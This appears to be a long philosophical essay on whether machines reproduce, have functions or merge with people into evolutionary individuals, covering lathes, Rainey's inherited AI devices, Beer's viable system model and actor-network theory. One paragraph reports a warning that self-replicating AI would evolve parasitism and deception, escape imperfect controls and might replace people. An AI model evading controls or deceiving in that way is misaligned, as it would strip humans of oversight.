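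They count against some of the claims about technology. A jet engine is a new kind of thing, so the compressors in its ancestry are not its parents in this sense. If the technium only gets bigger, it has grown without producing a new individual. Growth and reproduction can be hard to tell apart, though. Hundreds of aspen trunks may rise from one root system, and botanists have argued for decades over whether such plants are reproducing or growing. The technium does not raise this difficulty, because Kelly describes only one and it has no offspring.

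Godfrey-Smith also divides things that reproduce into three classes. A *simple* reproducer, such as a bacterium, makes another of its kind with its own machinery. A *collective* reproducer, such as an animal made of cells, has parts that can themselves reproduce. A *scaffolded* reproducer depends on machinery outside itself to copy it.

Retroviruses such as HIV are scaffolded reproducers. The virus carries its genes as RNA, and when it infects a cell, a copy of the sequence enters the cell's DNA. The cell later transcribes this copy back into RNA and makes the proteins for a new coat. The cell builds the entire new particle, and except by accident, none of the matter comes from the parent. Yet small variations in the parent reliably appear in its offspring, and retroviruses evolve.

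Butler was right that something can reproduce even if it depends on a partner. If machines could not reproduce because people do the work, then HIV, which relies on human cells to copy it, could not reproduce either.

The outside help can even come from something nonliving. *Ecological scaffolding*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, gives the example of mats of cells in a pond that cannot float, so they form around reeds. Each mat eventually grows too heavy and collapses. But if new mats can form at the same reed or at others, something like reproduction occurs among whole mats as well as cells. A wooden post would presumably work as well as a reed.

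A machine could in principle reproduce without scaffolding. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that in about 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that made others like itself, with slight accidental variations. Natural selection would act on these machines, because those that found fuel most easily would last longest. Marshall's machine would be a simple reproducer, while the machines in Butler's treatise would be scaffolded and perhaps also collective reproducers.

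### What a lathe passes on

Even if outside help is acceptable, it matters what the machine contributes to its own copying. Godfrey-Smith requires new individuals to come mainly from particular earlier ones, and a watch contributes nothing to the next watch if watchmakers work only from drawings. Machine tools are a better example for Butler, because workshops use them to cut parts for other machine tools.

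A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. When it cuts a screw thread, gears connect the spinning metal to a long threaded rod, called the lead screw, which moves the tool along at a steady rate. The spacing of the new thread depends on the gears and on the lead screw's thread. Suppose a workshop uses a lathe to cut the lead screw for another lathe of the same model. If the old screw's thread is spaced slightly too widely at some point, the new one will have the same error there unless a machinist corrects it. The old lathe passes on one of its features without supplying any of the new screw's metal.

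We can find out what else the old lathe passes on by imagining a change to it and checking whether the new lathe would change too. If someone repaints the old lathe or fits a longer handle, the new one is unaffected, because its builders follow the drawings. If someone alters the drawings, the new lathe changes even though the old one has not. The same check would work on an AI model that helps train its successor.

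By this check, a lathe is more like a prion than a retrovirus. A prion, the kind of misfolded protein that causes mad cow disease, makes other proteins of the same kind fold as it does. It doesn't determine whether those proteins exist or what amino acids they consist of. A virus determines much more about its offspring, because its sequence specifies the proteins of the new coat. Godfrey-Smith calls the prion "very dubious" as a case of reproduction, and the lathe seems at least as dubious.

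The lathe may even pass on less than a prion does, because a new machine inherits less from the last one when people correct it more thoroughly. A good machinist measures the errors in the old screw and removes them from the new one. Machine tools could hardly have become so accurate without this correction.

Butler could reply that we should consider a whole workshop rather than one lathe. Its lathes, milling machines and grinders might together cut every metal part of a new set of machines, and they would determine more about the new machines than any one of them does alone. But the sizes and shapes would still come mostly from the drawings.

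The design may therefore be what reproduces. People copy drawings from earlier drawings, and a workshop turns them into machines, somewhat as a cell turns a viral sequence into virus particles. On this view the old lathe is part of the scaffolding. The comparison is not exact, because a lathe does not contain its drawings the way a virus contains its sequence. However, a rival firm can buy a lathe, measure every part and build its own from the measurements. The purchased lathe is then the model, and there is a much stronger case for calling it a parent.

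### Parent and offspring as one system

Even if machines reproduce, it doesn't follow that their role in reproduction is a function. Organizational theorists have had trouble with this step even for animals. A *cross-generation function* helps produce a new organism but does nothing to maintain the existing one. Semen is the usual example. It meets C2 in the father, whose body produces it, but it meets C1 only in the offspring, to which it contributes. In 2006 Craig Delancey concluded that organizational theorists need two definitions of function, one for parts that sustain an organism and one for parts that reproduce it.

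Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reply that one definition is enough. They begin with a single body, which replaces its matter and changes shape as it develops. If we counted each stage as a different system, no body would maintain itself, because each stage would only produce the next. They argue that we count the stages as one system because each passes its organization to the next through an unbroken material connection.

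Reproduction does this too. The offspring inherits some of the parent's matter and, with it, a self-maintaining organization. Parent and offspring therefore form one self-maintaining system that outlasts either of them, and semen meets all the conditions within that system. They say that whether we look at one organism or at the pair is only a question of "zooming".

A critic might object that this makes the standard for identity too easy to meet, because a parent and an adult child can live in different countries and do nothing to maintain each other. Saborido and colleagues accept that parent and child are separate organisms. They claim only that the boundaries of a self-maintaining organization need not coincide with those of an organism.

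To explain the function of semen, Saborido and colleagues look for one particular organization that continues through material connections, rather than appealing to what semen does for a lineage or a species. Calling a series of lathes a lineage is therefore not enough to make it qualify. Two lathes fail this test because no part of the old one goes into the new one. Moving a bolt across would connect them materially, but it would hardly give the lathes a new function. The more basic problem is that the old lathe never maintained itself, so it has no self-maintaining organization to pass on.

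Godfrey-Smith uses the example of viruses to reject the philosopher of biology James Griesemer's view that reproduction requires parents to supply some of the offspring's matter. Saborido and colleagues, who rely on Griesemer, answer in a note that the example is not relevant to them because virus particles are not self-maintaining organizations. Both positions can be right if a thing can reproduce well enough to evolve without having any cross-generation functions. A lineage of machines could reproduce in this way.

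The lathe's role is easier to explain if we treat the town as the system. An organizationally closed town exists before the old lathe wears out and continues after the new one starts work. By cutting a lead screw for its replacement, the old lathe helps maintain the town, as bone marrow helps maintain a body by producing new blood cells. This would be an ordinary function within a single system, and explaining it would not require treating the lathes as parent and offspring.

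A more convincing case of a cross-generation function would be a town that founds another town. Suppose settlers leave with a pump, a lathe and a set of drawings, and the new town can eventually maintain itself. Parts of the old town have then become parts of the new one, and the new town's organization has come from the old one's. If a lathe that stayed behind cut the parts for the settlers' lathe, it contributed to a system that spans both towns. This is very different from Butler's picture, because a community of people reproduces together with its machines. Whether natural selection could act on such communities is a separate question.

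### What the machines do for people

One thing can reproduce through another without helping to maintain it. Clover feeds the bees that pollinate it, but HIV often kills the cells that copy it. So even if machines reproduce through people, that is only half of what closure requires, because the machines would also have to help maintain the people.

Butler thought machines reproduce through people. According to the treatise, if people lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make more, the human race would be extinct within six weeks, apart from a few miserable survivors. The six-week figure is satirical, but people do depend on machines. However, the thought experiment removes every tool at once, including knives and clothes, so it doesn't show whether people depend on any one lineage. Cigarette-making machines have gone through many generations even though their products shorten customers'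 lives, so Logan's claim that technologies die out unless they help their hosts survive seems to be false of them. By contrast, the treatise argues that machines have "preyed upon" people's preference for material over spiritual interests.

Whether the cigarette machine has a function depends on how we define function. Gerhard Schlosser holds that a trait has a function when, in a suitably complex system, it does something needed to produce the same type of trait again. The cigarette machine could meet this definition, since sales of its cigarettes pay for more machines. Saborido and colleagues point out that definitions of this kind might also give functions to cancerous traits. Their own definition requires a contribution to the whole system, and a cigarette machine makes one only if its sales do more to sustain its community than smoking does to damage it.

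On Peter McLaughlin's account, making copies does not give a machine interests. He holds that any self-reproducing system has a good of its own, even if it is not alive, but by self-reproduction he means that the system's own activity continually makes it what it is. Organisms reproduce themselves in this sense, which is why things can go well or badly for them. A lathe that cuts a lead screw for another lathe is not maintaining itself, and the work slightly wears down its own lead screw.

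## Whether humans and machines could become one evolutionary individual

When settlers take copies of a town's machines and start a new town, people and machines reproduce together. If towns differed in ways their daughter towns inherited, and some produced more daughter towns than others, natural selection could act on towns as it does on animals. Each town would then be an *evolutionary individual*, a unit that varies, reproduces and inherits as a whole. Separate organisms have merged into new individuals several times in the history of life, and some biologists think people and AI systems could do the same.

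### Mitochondria and bodies

In a *major transition in individuality*, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed this criterion in 1995, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. One of these bacteria began living inside another microbe, an archaeon, and the partnership became the kind of cell that makes up plants and animals. Mitochondria have since lost most of their genes and cannot live outside a cell. They still divide, but their descendants survive only if the cell's descendants do.

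Bodies arose when cells of a single kind stayed together after dividing. A liver cell can still divide, but its line ends when the animal dies, because only eggs and sperm carry the animal's genes into the next generation. Biologists call this kind of union between relatives *fraternal*. They call a union of unlike partners, such as the one that produced mitochondria, *egalitarian*.

Both examples have the usual features of a transition. The parts reproduce together, do different jobs and can no longer live alone, and some mechanism suppresses conflict among them. Bodies, for example, have ways to stop cancer cells from multiplying and harming the rest of the body.

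Cooperation alone would not make humans and machines one evolutionary individual. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* distinguishes between forming a cooperative group and that group becoming an evolutionary entity. For example, a factory's workers and machines may cooperate closely for decades without the factory reproducing.

### An inherited device

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that an egalitarian transition between people and AI devices is "imminently realizable". He thinks a fraternal transition, in which people would become something like bees in a hive, is very unlikely.

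People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Devices that learn from their owners vary too, because each adjusts to a different person, but they don't reproduce. Rainey imagines a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy their device's contents to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit their parents' genes together with algorithms shaped by their parents' use. If some combinations of person and device led to more children than others, selection would act on the combinations.

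For this to work, the device must affect how many children its owner has, and the children must inherit whatever made the difference. Rainey thinks phones already meet the first requirement to some extent, since they influence people's health and choice of partner. The law would impose the second requirement, inheritance, from outside, much as reeds in a pond make mats of cells reproduce. Rainey expects selection to favour pairings in which the person and the device increasingly depend on each other, until the law is no longer needed to keep them together.

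His evidence that an outside rule can have this effect comes from bacteria. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so that a balanced community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and started two new ones from each of the others, using about a hundred cells for each new community. Green cells grew faster and took over when the researchers chose communities at random, but yellow communities remained after 35 rounds when they chose by colour.

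The experiment shows that selection can act on partnerships between strains that had no previous tie, but not that the strains came to depend on each other. Rainey infers that dependence from mathematical models. The experiment's 35 rounds took ten weeks, whereas 35 human generations would take almost 900 years, and it's hard to imagine parents handing down recognizable software for that long.

Rainey answers that AI, unlike a hammer, learns and responds as people use it, so dependence could develop quickly. This is plausible, but people can come to depend on a device within a few years without it affecting how many children anyone has. Such dependence would come from learning, not from selection on human-machine pairs.

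### Later versions of the proposal

In 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg considered a single AI system spread throughout society. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they suggested that people could become subcomponents of an entity coordinated by AI.

A system like this might never reproduce, which makes it an odd candidate for an evolutionary individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts that it would remain largely outside that category, although it could change how selection acts on people. He also considers AI systems that copy themselves and become people's symbiotic partners, but he finds the inherited device the clearest candidate.

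The 1995 criterion requires parts that once reproduced separately, as mitochondria and their hosts did. AI devices never have, so the inherited device doesn't fit it. Rainey calls such a transition *autogenic*, meaning that one lineage produces the new component, and he requires only that the combination have its own parents and offspring. His closest biological precedent is a few contagious cancers, such as the facial tumour of Tasmanian devils. Each began as cells in one animal's body and now evolves as a separate lineage. But these cancers are parasites, so they show only that a lineage can produce something that evolves, not that the two will then merge.

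Rainey adds that nothing guarantees people a leading role. The archaeon's descendants became the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium's became mitochondria. People could end up in the mitochondria's position. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* notes that he sets out conditions for recognizing a transition and does not predict one.

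### Human groups as a rival candidate

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021) that human inheritance is shifting from genes to culture, and that this also shifts individuality from the person to the cultural group. The transition they describe doesn't require AI. In later work they argue that culture often solves problems before genetic evolution can. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives eyeglasses and surgery as examples. On this view, machines would be part of a group's culture, and the group would be the new individual.

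Human groups have some of the features of an evolutionary individual. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that at some point the knowledge of early human groups outgrew what any one person could master, which made specialists irreversibly dependent on one another. Waring and Wood say their theory is testable and propose a way to measure how fast the transition is happening.

The case for treating human societies as evolutionary individuals is weakest on reproduction. Rainey objects that human societies don't leave offspring societies as beehives leave new colonies. He compares one society expanding and replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. Ideas also spread between societies, so a society's culture need not come from a parent society. Waring and Wood describe the transition as ongoing, so the lack of offspring societies doesn't refute them, but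 it does mean that a group's success is not yet evidence that the group is an individual.

### When the group gains and the design loses

Selection between groups can still matter when groups are not full individuals. A device design might help a whole group of households, perhaps by sharing its computing power with neighbours, but be copied more slowly as a result. Other designs would then spread faster within each group, but this one could still spread overall if the groups that use it are successful enough, compared with other groups, to make up for its slower copying.

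The *Price equation* separates these two effects. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, describes it as a minimal description of any evolutionary system. For groups of equal size, it is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the share of a group's households that use the design, and w is the group's output per member, the average number of next-generation households per current household. A bar marks the average across groups, and Δ marks a change over one generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures whether groups where more households use the design tend to have higher output per member. The last term, E(w Δz), is the average change in z within groups, weighted by w.

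Take two groups with these invented figures:

| Group | Share now | Output per member | Change in share | Share next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

The average share is 0.5 and the average output is 1.3. Group A is 0.3 above both averages and group B is 0.3 below both, so the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The within-group term is the average of 1.6 × (−0.05) and 1.0 × (−0.05), which is −0.065. Adding them gives 0.025, and dividing by the average output of 1.3 gives about 0.019. The design's overall share therefore rises from 0.50 to about 0.519.

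We can check this by counting households. If each group starts with 100, group A leaves 160, of which 120 use the design, and group B leaves 100, of which 15 do. In total, 135 of 260 households use it, or 51.9%. The design's share fell in both groups but rose overall because the group where it was more common grew faster. The gain is small enough that a fall of 0.07 in each group, instead of 0.05, would have made the within-group term −0.091 and reduced the design's overall share.

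The gain also depends on the groups staying different. If households now swap devices until the design's share is 0.519 in both groups, and a group's output depends only on that share, the two groups have the same output and the between-group term falls to zero. If the design still loses 0.05 inside each group, its overall share drops to about 0.469 in the next generation.

A positive between-group term doesn't make the groups evolutionary individuals. In this example, the groups grow at different rates, but neither founds another group. A useful design can also spread without selection. If households in both groups copied the design because they saw that it worked, the within-group term could be positive and account for all of the spread. Nettle thinks such biases in transmission may explain more of the apparent design in culture than selection does, and that culture is a system of inheritance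 only as a metaphor or an idealization. If so, Waring and Wood's argument is much weaker, because it starts from a shift in inheritance.

### What could separate a person from a device

Swapping is a problem for Rainey's proposal too. People sell phones, change brands and borrow one another's software, and a company can send the same update to millions of devices overnight. All of this weakens the link between what a parent's device does and what a child's does. Mitochondria, by contrast, normally pass from mother to child and don't move between families.

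Rainey's law would therefore have to require parents to copy files and also stop later updates from overwriting what the child inherited. Rainey doubts that the information could be free of external influence, and he worries that states or religious groups might alter it for their own ends. He presents this mainly as a danger of the transition, but it is also a reason to doubt that the transition would happen. If a government rewrote every device in each generation, it would be controlling people, and the pairs would inherit little from their parents.

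People can still have children without AI devices. Rainey concedes that the devices would depend on people but people would not, at first, fully depend on the devices. He expects selection to make the dependence mutual. But even full mutual dependence would not produce one individual. Maize, for example, can hardly spread its seeds without farmers, and some farming communities could not survive without maize. Yet a child of those farmers is not born with a particular line of maize, and seed from one family's field can feed another family's children.

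If AI systems reproduced by themselves, inheritance would be a smaller problem but conflict would be a bigger one. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish cases in which people control which systems reproduce, as breeders do, from cases in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that selfish replication in an open environment reliably leads to parasitism and deception, and they warn that imperfect controls on reproduction would favour systems that escaped them. They think AI might dominate or replace people instead of merging with them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close this is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which supports taking the risk seriously but doesn't show that it is near.

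### Selection and closure come apart

Organizational closure requires that parts maintain one another, whereas evolutionary individuality requires that a whole have offspring that resemble it. A mule, for example, maintains its body as well as a horse does but almost never has offspring. Similarly, the town with the pump could keep its people and machines going for centuries without founding another town. Firms are a similar case on Rainey's account, because they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce.

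Selection can also act on something that isn't closed. At the start of the experiment, the red and green bacteria did nothing to maintain each other, and a community was just two populations in the same well. The researchers could still select among communities because they decided which ones left offspring.

Rainey's person and device might be another example. Like the patient with the pacemaker, the owner cannot maintain the hardware herself. The algorithms are a harder case, because her use keeps adjusting them and her copying preserves them, but they need working hardware that she cannot provide. Even if everything in Rainey's scenario happened, the two systems would have different boundaries, because selection would act on a person with a device, while any system that maintained the device would have to include factories and their workers.

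If inherited algorithms spread because of what they did for earlier owners, selected-effects theorists could say they have a function in the human-machine pair. On the organizational account, by contrast, their function would depend on the larger system that keeps the devices working, whether or not that system ever reproduces.

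## Whether the system regulates itself: Beer's viable system model

A system of people and machines has to keep its parts working through storms, shortages and breakdowns. The town with the pump could pass the closure test even if its pump always ran at one speed and its engineers serviced it on the same day every year. But if a water main burst, someone would have to close the right valves and ration the remaining water, or the town might lose the people who mend the pump. Some organizational theorists now think that even a cell must regulate itself, as well as having parts that maintain one another. The British management consultant Stafford Beer worked out what an organization needs to regulate itself, and called the result the *viable system model*.

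### Control over the parts

Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, argues that closure is too minimal to explain how organisms stay alive. A cell makes the energy-carrying molecule ATP from glucose only when ATP is low, and it divides only at certain moments. He concludes that in an organism "there cannot be closure without regulation". He describes a regulator as a *second-order constraint*, which acts on other constraints instead of on production or repair. For example, some enzymes called kinases switch other enzymes on or off in response to a signal.

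Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, distinguish regulation from *dynamic stability*, in which a network absorbs a disturbance because its parts are closely coupled. If the product of a chain of reactions inhibits an enzyme at the start of the chain, production slows as the product builds up. They count this as stability because no separate part regulates the chain. By contrast, a swimming bacterium has receptors that detect chemicals in the water. When the chemicals change, a signalling protein moves from the receptors to the motors that drive its tail-like flagella, and the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a new direction. The bacterium's metabolism makes the protein and powers the motors but doesn't determine when they change direction.

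Their checklist for regulation has five conditions:

1. The system produces the regulator.
2. The regulator works on its own time scale, decoupled from the processes it regulates.
3. Specific changes inside or outside the system trigger it, and not a change in how much of the regulator there is.
4. It shifts the system from one way of running to another.
5. The new way of running copes with the change.

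An electricity grid has both stability and something like regulation. If a power station fails, the heavy rotors in the other stations slow down only gradually, which is stability. If controllers then cut off some districts to save the rest, they shift the grid to another way of running, and they seem to meet the last four conditions. Whether they also meet the first depends on where they and their equipment come from.

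Bich notes that the theorists who attribute closure to ecosystems do not attribute regulation to them, so on his revised account ecosystems have no purposes of their own, at least not in the biological sense. He leaves open whether some ecosystem could be regulated. A waterworks with a control room may therefore resemble an organism more closely than a forest does with respect to regulation.

### How many responses are enough

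The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) uses *variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to mean the number of distinguishable states something can have. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organizations.) His *law of requisite variety* sets a numerical limit on how far a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes.

Suppose a grid faces 64 kinds of disturbance and its controllers have 8 responses. Assume that if they always gave the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Two disturbances can then end in the same outcome only if the controllers respond to them differently. So at most 8 disturbances can share an outcome, and there must be at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 kinds of outcome. In general,

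number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

In bits, or logarithms to base 2, the disturbances have a variety of 6 and the responses a variety of 3, which leaves at least 3 bits of variety in the outcomes, or 8 outcomes. Ashby's slogan, which the Cybernetics Society reproduces, was that "only variety can destroy variety". To get the same outcome every time, such as customers keeping their power, the controllers would need 64 responses and enough information to tell the disturbances apart.

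The limit depends on the assumption that there is no buffering. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that buffering can reduce variety without any matching response. A bacterium looking for food can only move at random more often or less often, yet it copes with a complicated environment. The grid's rotors are also a buffer, making many small disturbances harmless before anyone acts.

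Nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong in an electricity company, so the calculation is rarely possible. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, thinks applying the law to institutions is more art than science. But the law can still reveal an obvious shortage of variety. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, gives the example of an order to cut all costs by 10%. However efficiently managers pass the order on, it treats every department alike, so it cannot deal with the differences between them.

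### The five subsystems in an electricity utility

Beer defined a viable system as one "capable of independent existence", though only in a suitable environment. An astronaut is viable even though she needs a space suit. He held that five subsystems are necessary and sufficient for viability, and that the same five occur in organisms, firms and states. He saw no need for separate models of people and machines, so we can place both in an electricity utility's subsystems:

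| Subsystem | People | Machines | If it is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: operations | Station and line crews | Turbines, lines, transformers | Customers get no power |
| Two: coordination | Schedulers | Scheduling software | Units get in one another's way |
| Three: internal control, with audit | Operations managers, inspectors | Meters, control-room computers | Units go short, or false reports go unnoticed |
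| Four: intelligence about the outside and the future | Forecasters, planners | Weather and demand models | The utility only reacts |
| Five: policy and identity | The board | Few or none | Nobody settles what the utility is for |

System Two might stop two stations from closing for maintenance in the same week. Managers in System Three divide money and repair crews among the districts, and their inspectors check the work directly, perhaps by opening a cabinet that a district has reported as serviced. Planners in System Four may see that electric cars will soon overload the lines. If the managers want the money for repairs and the planners want it for new lines, System Five has to decide.

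Each operating unit in System One must itself be a viable system with the same five subsystems. The utility's northern district, for example, needs its own crews, schedules, managers, forecasts and policy. A turbine can't be an operating unit on its own because it doesn't plan anything, but a turbine and its crew might be part of one. Beer also thought the units should have as much freedom as possible "short of threatening the integrity of the whole", as Corfield (2023) puts it in *Stafford Beer*. The northern district could decide when to trim trees near its lines, but not the frequency at which its generators run.

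Beer extends this nesting down to cells and molecules and up to the planet, although it is unclear how a molecule could have a policy. He also says that the boundaries of any viable system are arbitrary and that each system belongs to infinitely many chains of nested systems. His model therefore helps little in deciding whether the factory that makes the transformers belongs to the utility's system.

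### What goes wrong

The faults Beer describes often involve two subsystems. If System Two is missing, the operating units fight over resources. If Four is missing, Five tends to collapse into Three. Beer explains that people in Five have usually come up through Three and feel uncomfortable with no clear duties beyond being wise, so they return to problems they understand. The directors of a utility might spend every storm telling repair crews where to go, while nobody plans for the next decade. Beer compares such an organization to a cat without its higher brain, which kicks when prodded but cannot look ahead.

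Even if all the subsystems exist, they may not communicate enough. Managers in Three become narrow and planners in Four become fanciful without regular contact with each other. Five can also fail to represent the utility to the larger system that contains it, for example to a government considering breaking it up. If a parent company takes over a subsidiary's sales or surplus money, the subsidiary may no longer be able to operate.

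These diagnoses are plausible, but Beer's evidence for them comes mostly from consultancy. He reports that an experienced user can find half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, sometimes including ones that managers have tried to hide. Speed doesn't show that the diagnoses are right, and he gives no comparison with organizations that did well despite the same faults. He also says that an organization can exist for now without being securely viable. This is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, because any long-lived organization with a missing subsystem can be called barely viable.

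### Project Cybersyn

Beer's largest trial of the model was in Chile. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) tells the history of the project alongside that of Salvador Allende's socialist government. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer in the government, wrote to Beer about the chance to apply his ideas on a national scale. The government was taking over much of Chile's industry and needed a way to manage it.

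The project, Cybersyn, was meant to regulate these nationalized firms. According to *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006), Beer guided a Chilean team that modeled the factories and built a network to send economic data quickly between the factory floor and the government. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used the telex network to track shortages and direct the trucks that were still running.

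The strike suggests that fast communication helped in an emergency, but it didn't test the five subsystems. Medina reports that Beer's team never completely implemented Cybersyn, and the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended it. We therefore don't know whether it could have managed the factories for long, or whether they would have done worse without it. The coup doesn't show that the model was wrong, either. Some of the testimony also comes from participants. One of them, who worked at the national development corporation, recalls in the Open University's *Developing a VS method through the viable systems model and Viplan* that the experience left "many seeds for personal transformation". His recollections are evidence of what the project meant to him, but they don't establish how well the factories ran.

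Even a complete Cybersyn would not have settled the question of production, because officials could have used the network to learn which factory needed a spare part, but not to make the part.

### Institutions that maintain themselves too well

In his preface to the second part of *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Beer went beyond self-regulation and argued that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic, or self-producing. His main reason was that institutions survive and keep their identity while much about them changes. But an electricity utility can survive for decades by buying its transformers from other firms, so its survival doesn't show that it produces itself.

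Combining Maturana and Varela's ideas with Ashby's, as Beer did, also raises a theoretical difficulty. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoietic theory is "radically incompatible" with Ashby's approach, despite some shared vocabulary, because the two have different foundations and apply mainly to different things. If they are right, Beer needed a separate argument to get from regulation to self-production.

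Beer thought self-production could be harmful in some parts of a system. The operating units in System One should maintain themselves because they produce the whole, but the other four subsystems exist to serve the whole. He called it *pathological autopoiesis* when one of these four starts to maintain itself in a way that harms the whole. For example, a utility's scheduling office might invent forms that only schedulers can process, then hire more schedulers to process them.

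The closure test can miss this fault. If the office and its forms maintain each other, neither drops out, even if the rest of the utility gets no benefit from them. They would fail the stricter condition that every member can be reached from every other by following the arrows, as the base on the Moon did. But a scheduling office that does a little useful work would still pass, because the arrows don't show how much each part contributes or consumes.

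### Whose purpose

We need some idea of what the utility is for before we can call the scheduling office a fault. Werner Ulrich, a critic of Beer's work in Chile, objected that the model can help managers pursue a given goal efficiently but gives them no way to judge whether the goal is good or who should have chosen it. The generals who overthrew Allende could have used the same telex machines to pursue their own goals.

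In his 1989 paper, Beer refers to his 1983 reply to Ulrich when he discusses who makes up System Five. He had assumed that in Chile it was the president, but Allende told him it was the people. Beer accepts that shareholders, employees, customers and others will give different answers about what an organization is for. He says that observers attribute purposes to it. He maintains that the model makes such disagreements explicit and does not create them.

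This is a good defence of the model as a tool for managers, who can't settle what a utility should do by drawing a diagram of it. But it doesn't help to show that the utility's machines have intrinsic functions, because such functions are supposed to be independent of what observers think. Bich borrows a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas between serving a purpose and having one. A thermostat serves a purpose by keeping a room at the temperature someone wants, but it has no purpose of its own. Similarly, System Five can decide that the utility is for providing cheap electricity, but that decision doesn't make the utility a self-maintaining system with a purpose of its own.

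A utility could have all five subsystems working well and still fail the first condition on the biologists' checklist. It may train its controllers, but other firms probably make the computers in its control room, just as they make its turbines and transformers. Bich and colleagues allow that some parts of a regulator may once have come ready-made from the environment, provided the system as a whole assembled the regulator. The utility might meet the condition under a generous reading, because it installs the computers and writes the rules for using them.

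That would still show only that the utility produces its regulator, not that it produces or maintains the turbines and lines it regulates. Beer's model requires neither, since a viable system may buy whatever it needs. So passing Beer's test is evidence that the utility can change what it does when conditions change. We would have to trace its repairs and replacements, including those that depend on its suppliers, to find out whether its people and machines also keep one another in existence.

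## Describing people and machines without a closed whole: actor-network theory

Someone who traces a utility's repairs may never arrive at a closed set of people and machines. Each supplier has its own suppliers, contractors come and go, and a part that the utility's workshop made last year may come from abroad this year. *Actor-network theory*, which the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour helped develop, is a way of describing such arrangements without looking for a closed set. An actor, in this theory, is anything that affects what others do, such as a person, a shellfish or a door hinge. Researchers follow the connections among actors wherever they lead and record how these connections form, hold and break.

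Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, describes the frustration behind actor-network theory. Social scientists who study a local scene soon notice that much of what shapes it comes from far away, so they turn to society, culture or structure to explain it. Those terms then seem too abstract, and the researchers again feel that something is missing.

### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

In the early 1970s, scallops were becoming scarce in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, and had almost disappeared from the waters off Brest. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, follows three marine biologists who had seen scallop farming in Japan. Growers there hung netted collectors in the sea, where larvae attached themselves and grew safe from predators. The biologists wanted to know whether the French species would attach itself too.

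Callon describes their work in four overlapping stages, which together he calls *translation*:

1. **Problematization.** The biologists defined the problem so that everyone needed their research. Fishermen needed it to protect their income, other scientists to learn about a neglected species, and the scallops to survive.
2. **Interessement.** They put something between each group and whatever might draw it away. Collectors shielded the larvae from starfish, currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, the biologists used meetings and graphs of the falling stock.
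3. **Enrolment.** They adjusted the plan until the others played their parts. For example, they learned that larvae attached best where the tidal currents were weakest.
4. **Mobilization.** About a hundred attached larvae came to stand for all the scallops in the bay, much as a few delegates stood for the fishermen. In November 1974 the biologists spoke for both at a meeting in Brest.

The alliance broke down in later years, when the collectors stayed empty and, one Christmas Eve, fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the biologists had been protecting on the seabed. Callon describes both events as masses disowning their representatives. He is following a rule he calls *generalized symmetry*, which requires the observer to use the same vocabulary for nature and society. He also refuses to take sides in the actors' disputes or to decide in advance which events are natural and which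 are social.

Callon's method covers both halves of the failure, the empty collectors and what the fishermen did on Christmas Eve. A study of only the larvae or only the fishermen would have missed one of them. It may seem silly to say that larvae "refused" to enter a net, and the word doesn't explain why they stayed away. Callon reports the biologists' own explanations, such as water temperature and predators, without judging them.

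Callon also uses the word "closure", but he means the end of a controversy, when nobody questions the spokesmen any more. This is unrelated to organizational closure, in which constraints maintain one another.

### A door in Paris

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) studies a smaller case, the door of La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris. He uses *delegation* to mean handing work to another person or to a thing.

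A wall keeps out cold and noise, but people need to get in. A hinged door saves them the work of breaking a hole in the wall and rebuilding it behind them, but visitors leave it open. The building's managers could hire a porter and would then have to discipline only one person instead of hundreds, but porters cost money and may fall asleep or wander off. A strong spring is cheaper, but it slams the door, so visitors have to hurry through and keep their distance from one another. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on its users *prescription*.

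Adding a hydraulic piston stops the door from slamming. The piston stores energy from whoever pushes the door open and releases it slowly to close the door. However, small children and frail people can't push hard enough to open it, and anyone carrying furniture struggles with it. One February the spring failed, and someone put up a note reading "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". "Groom" is the French trade name for the device. Visitors again had to close the door themselves, and when Latour passed, it was open.

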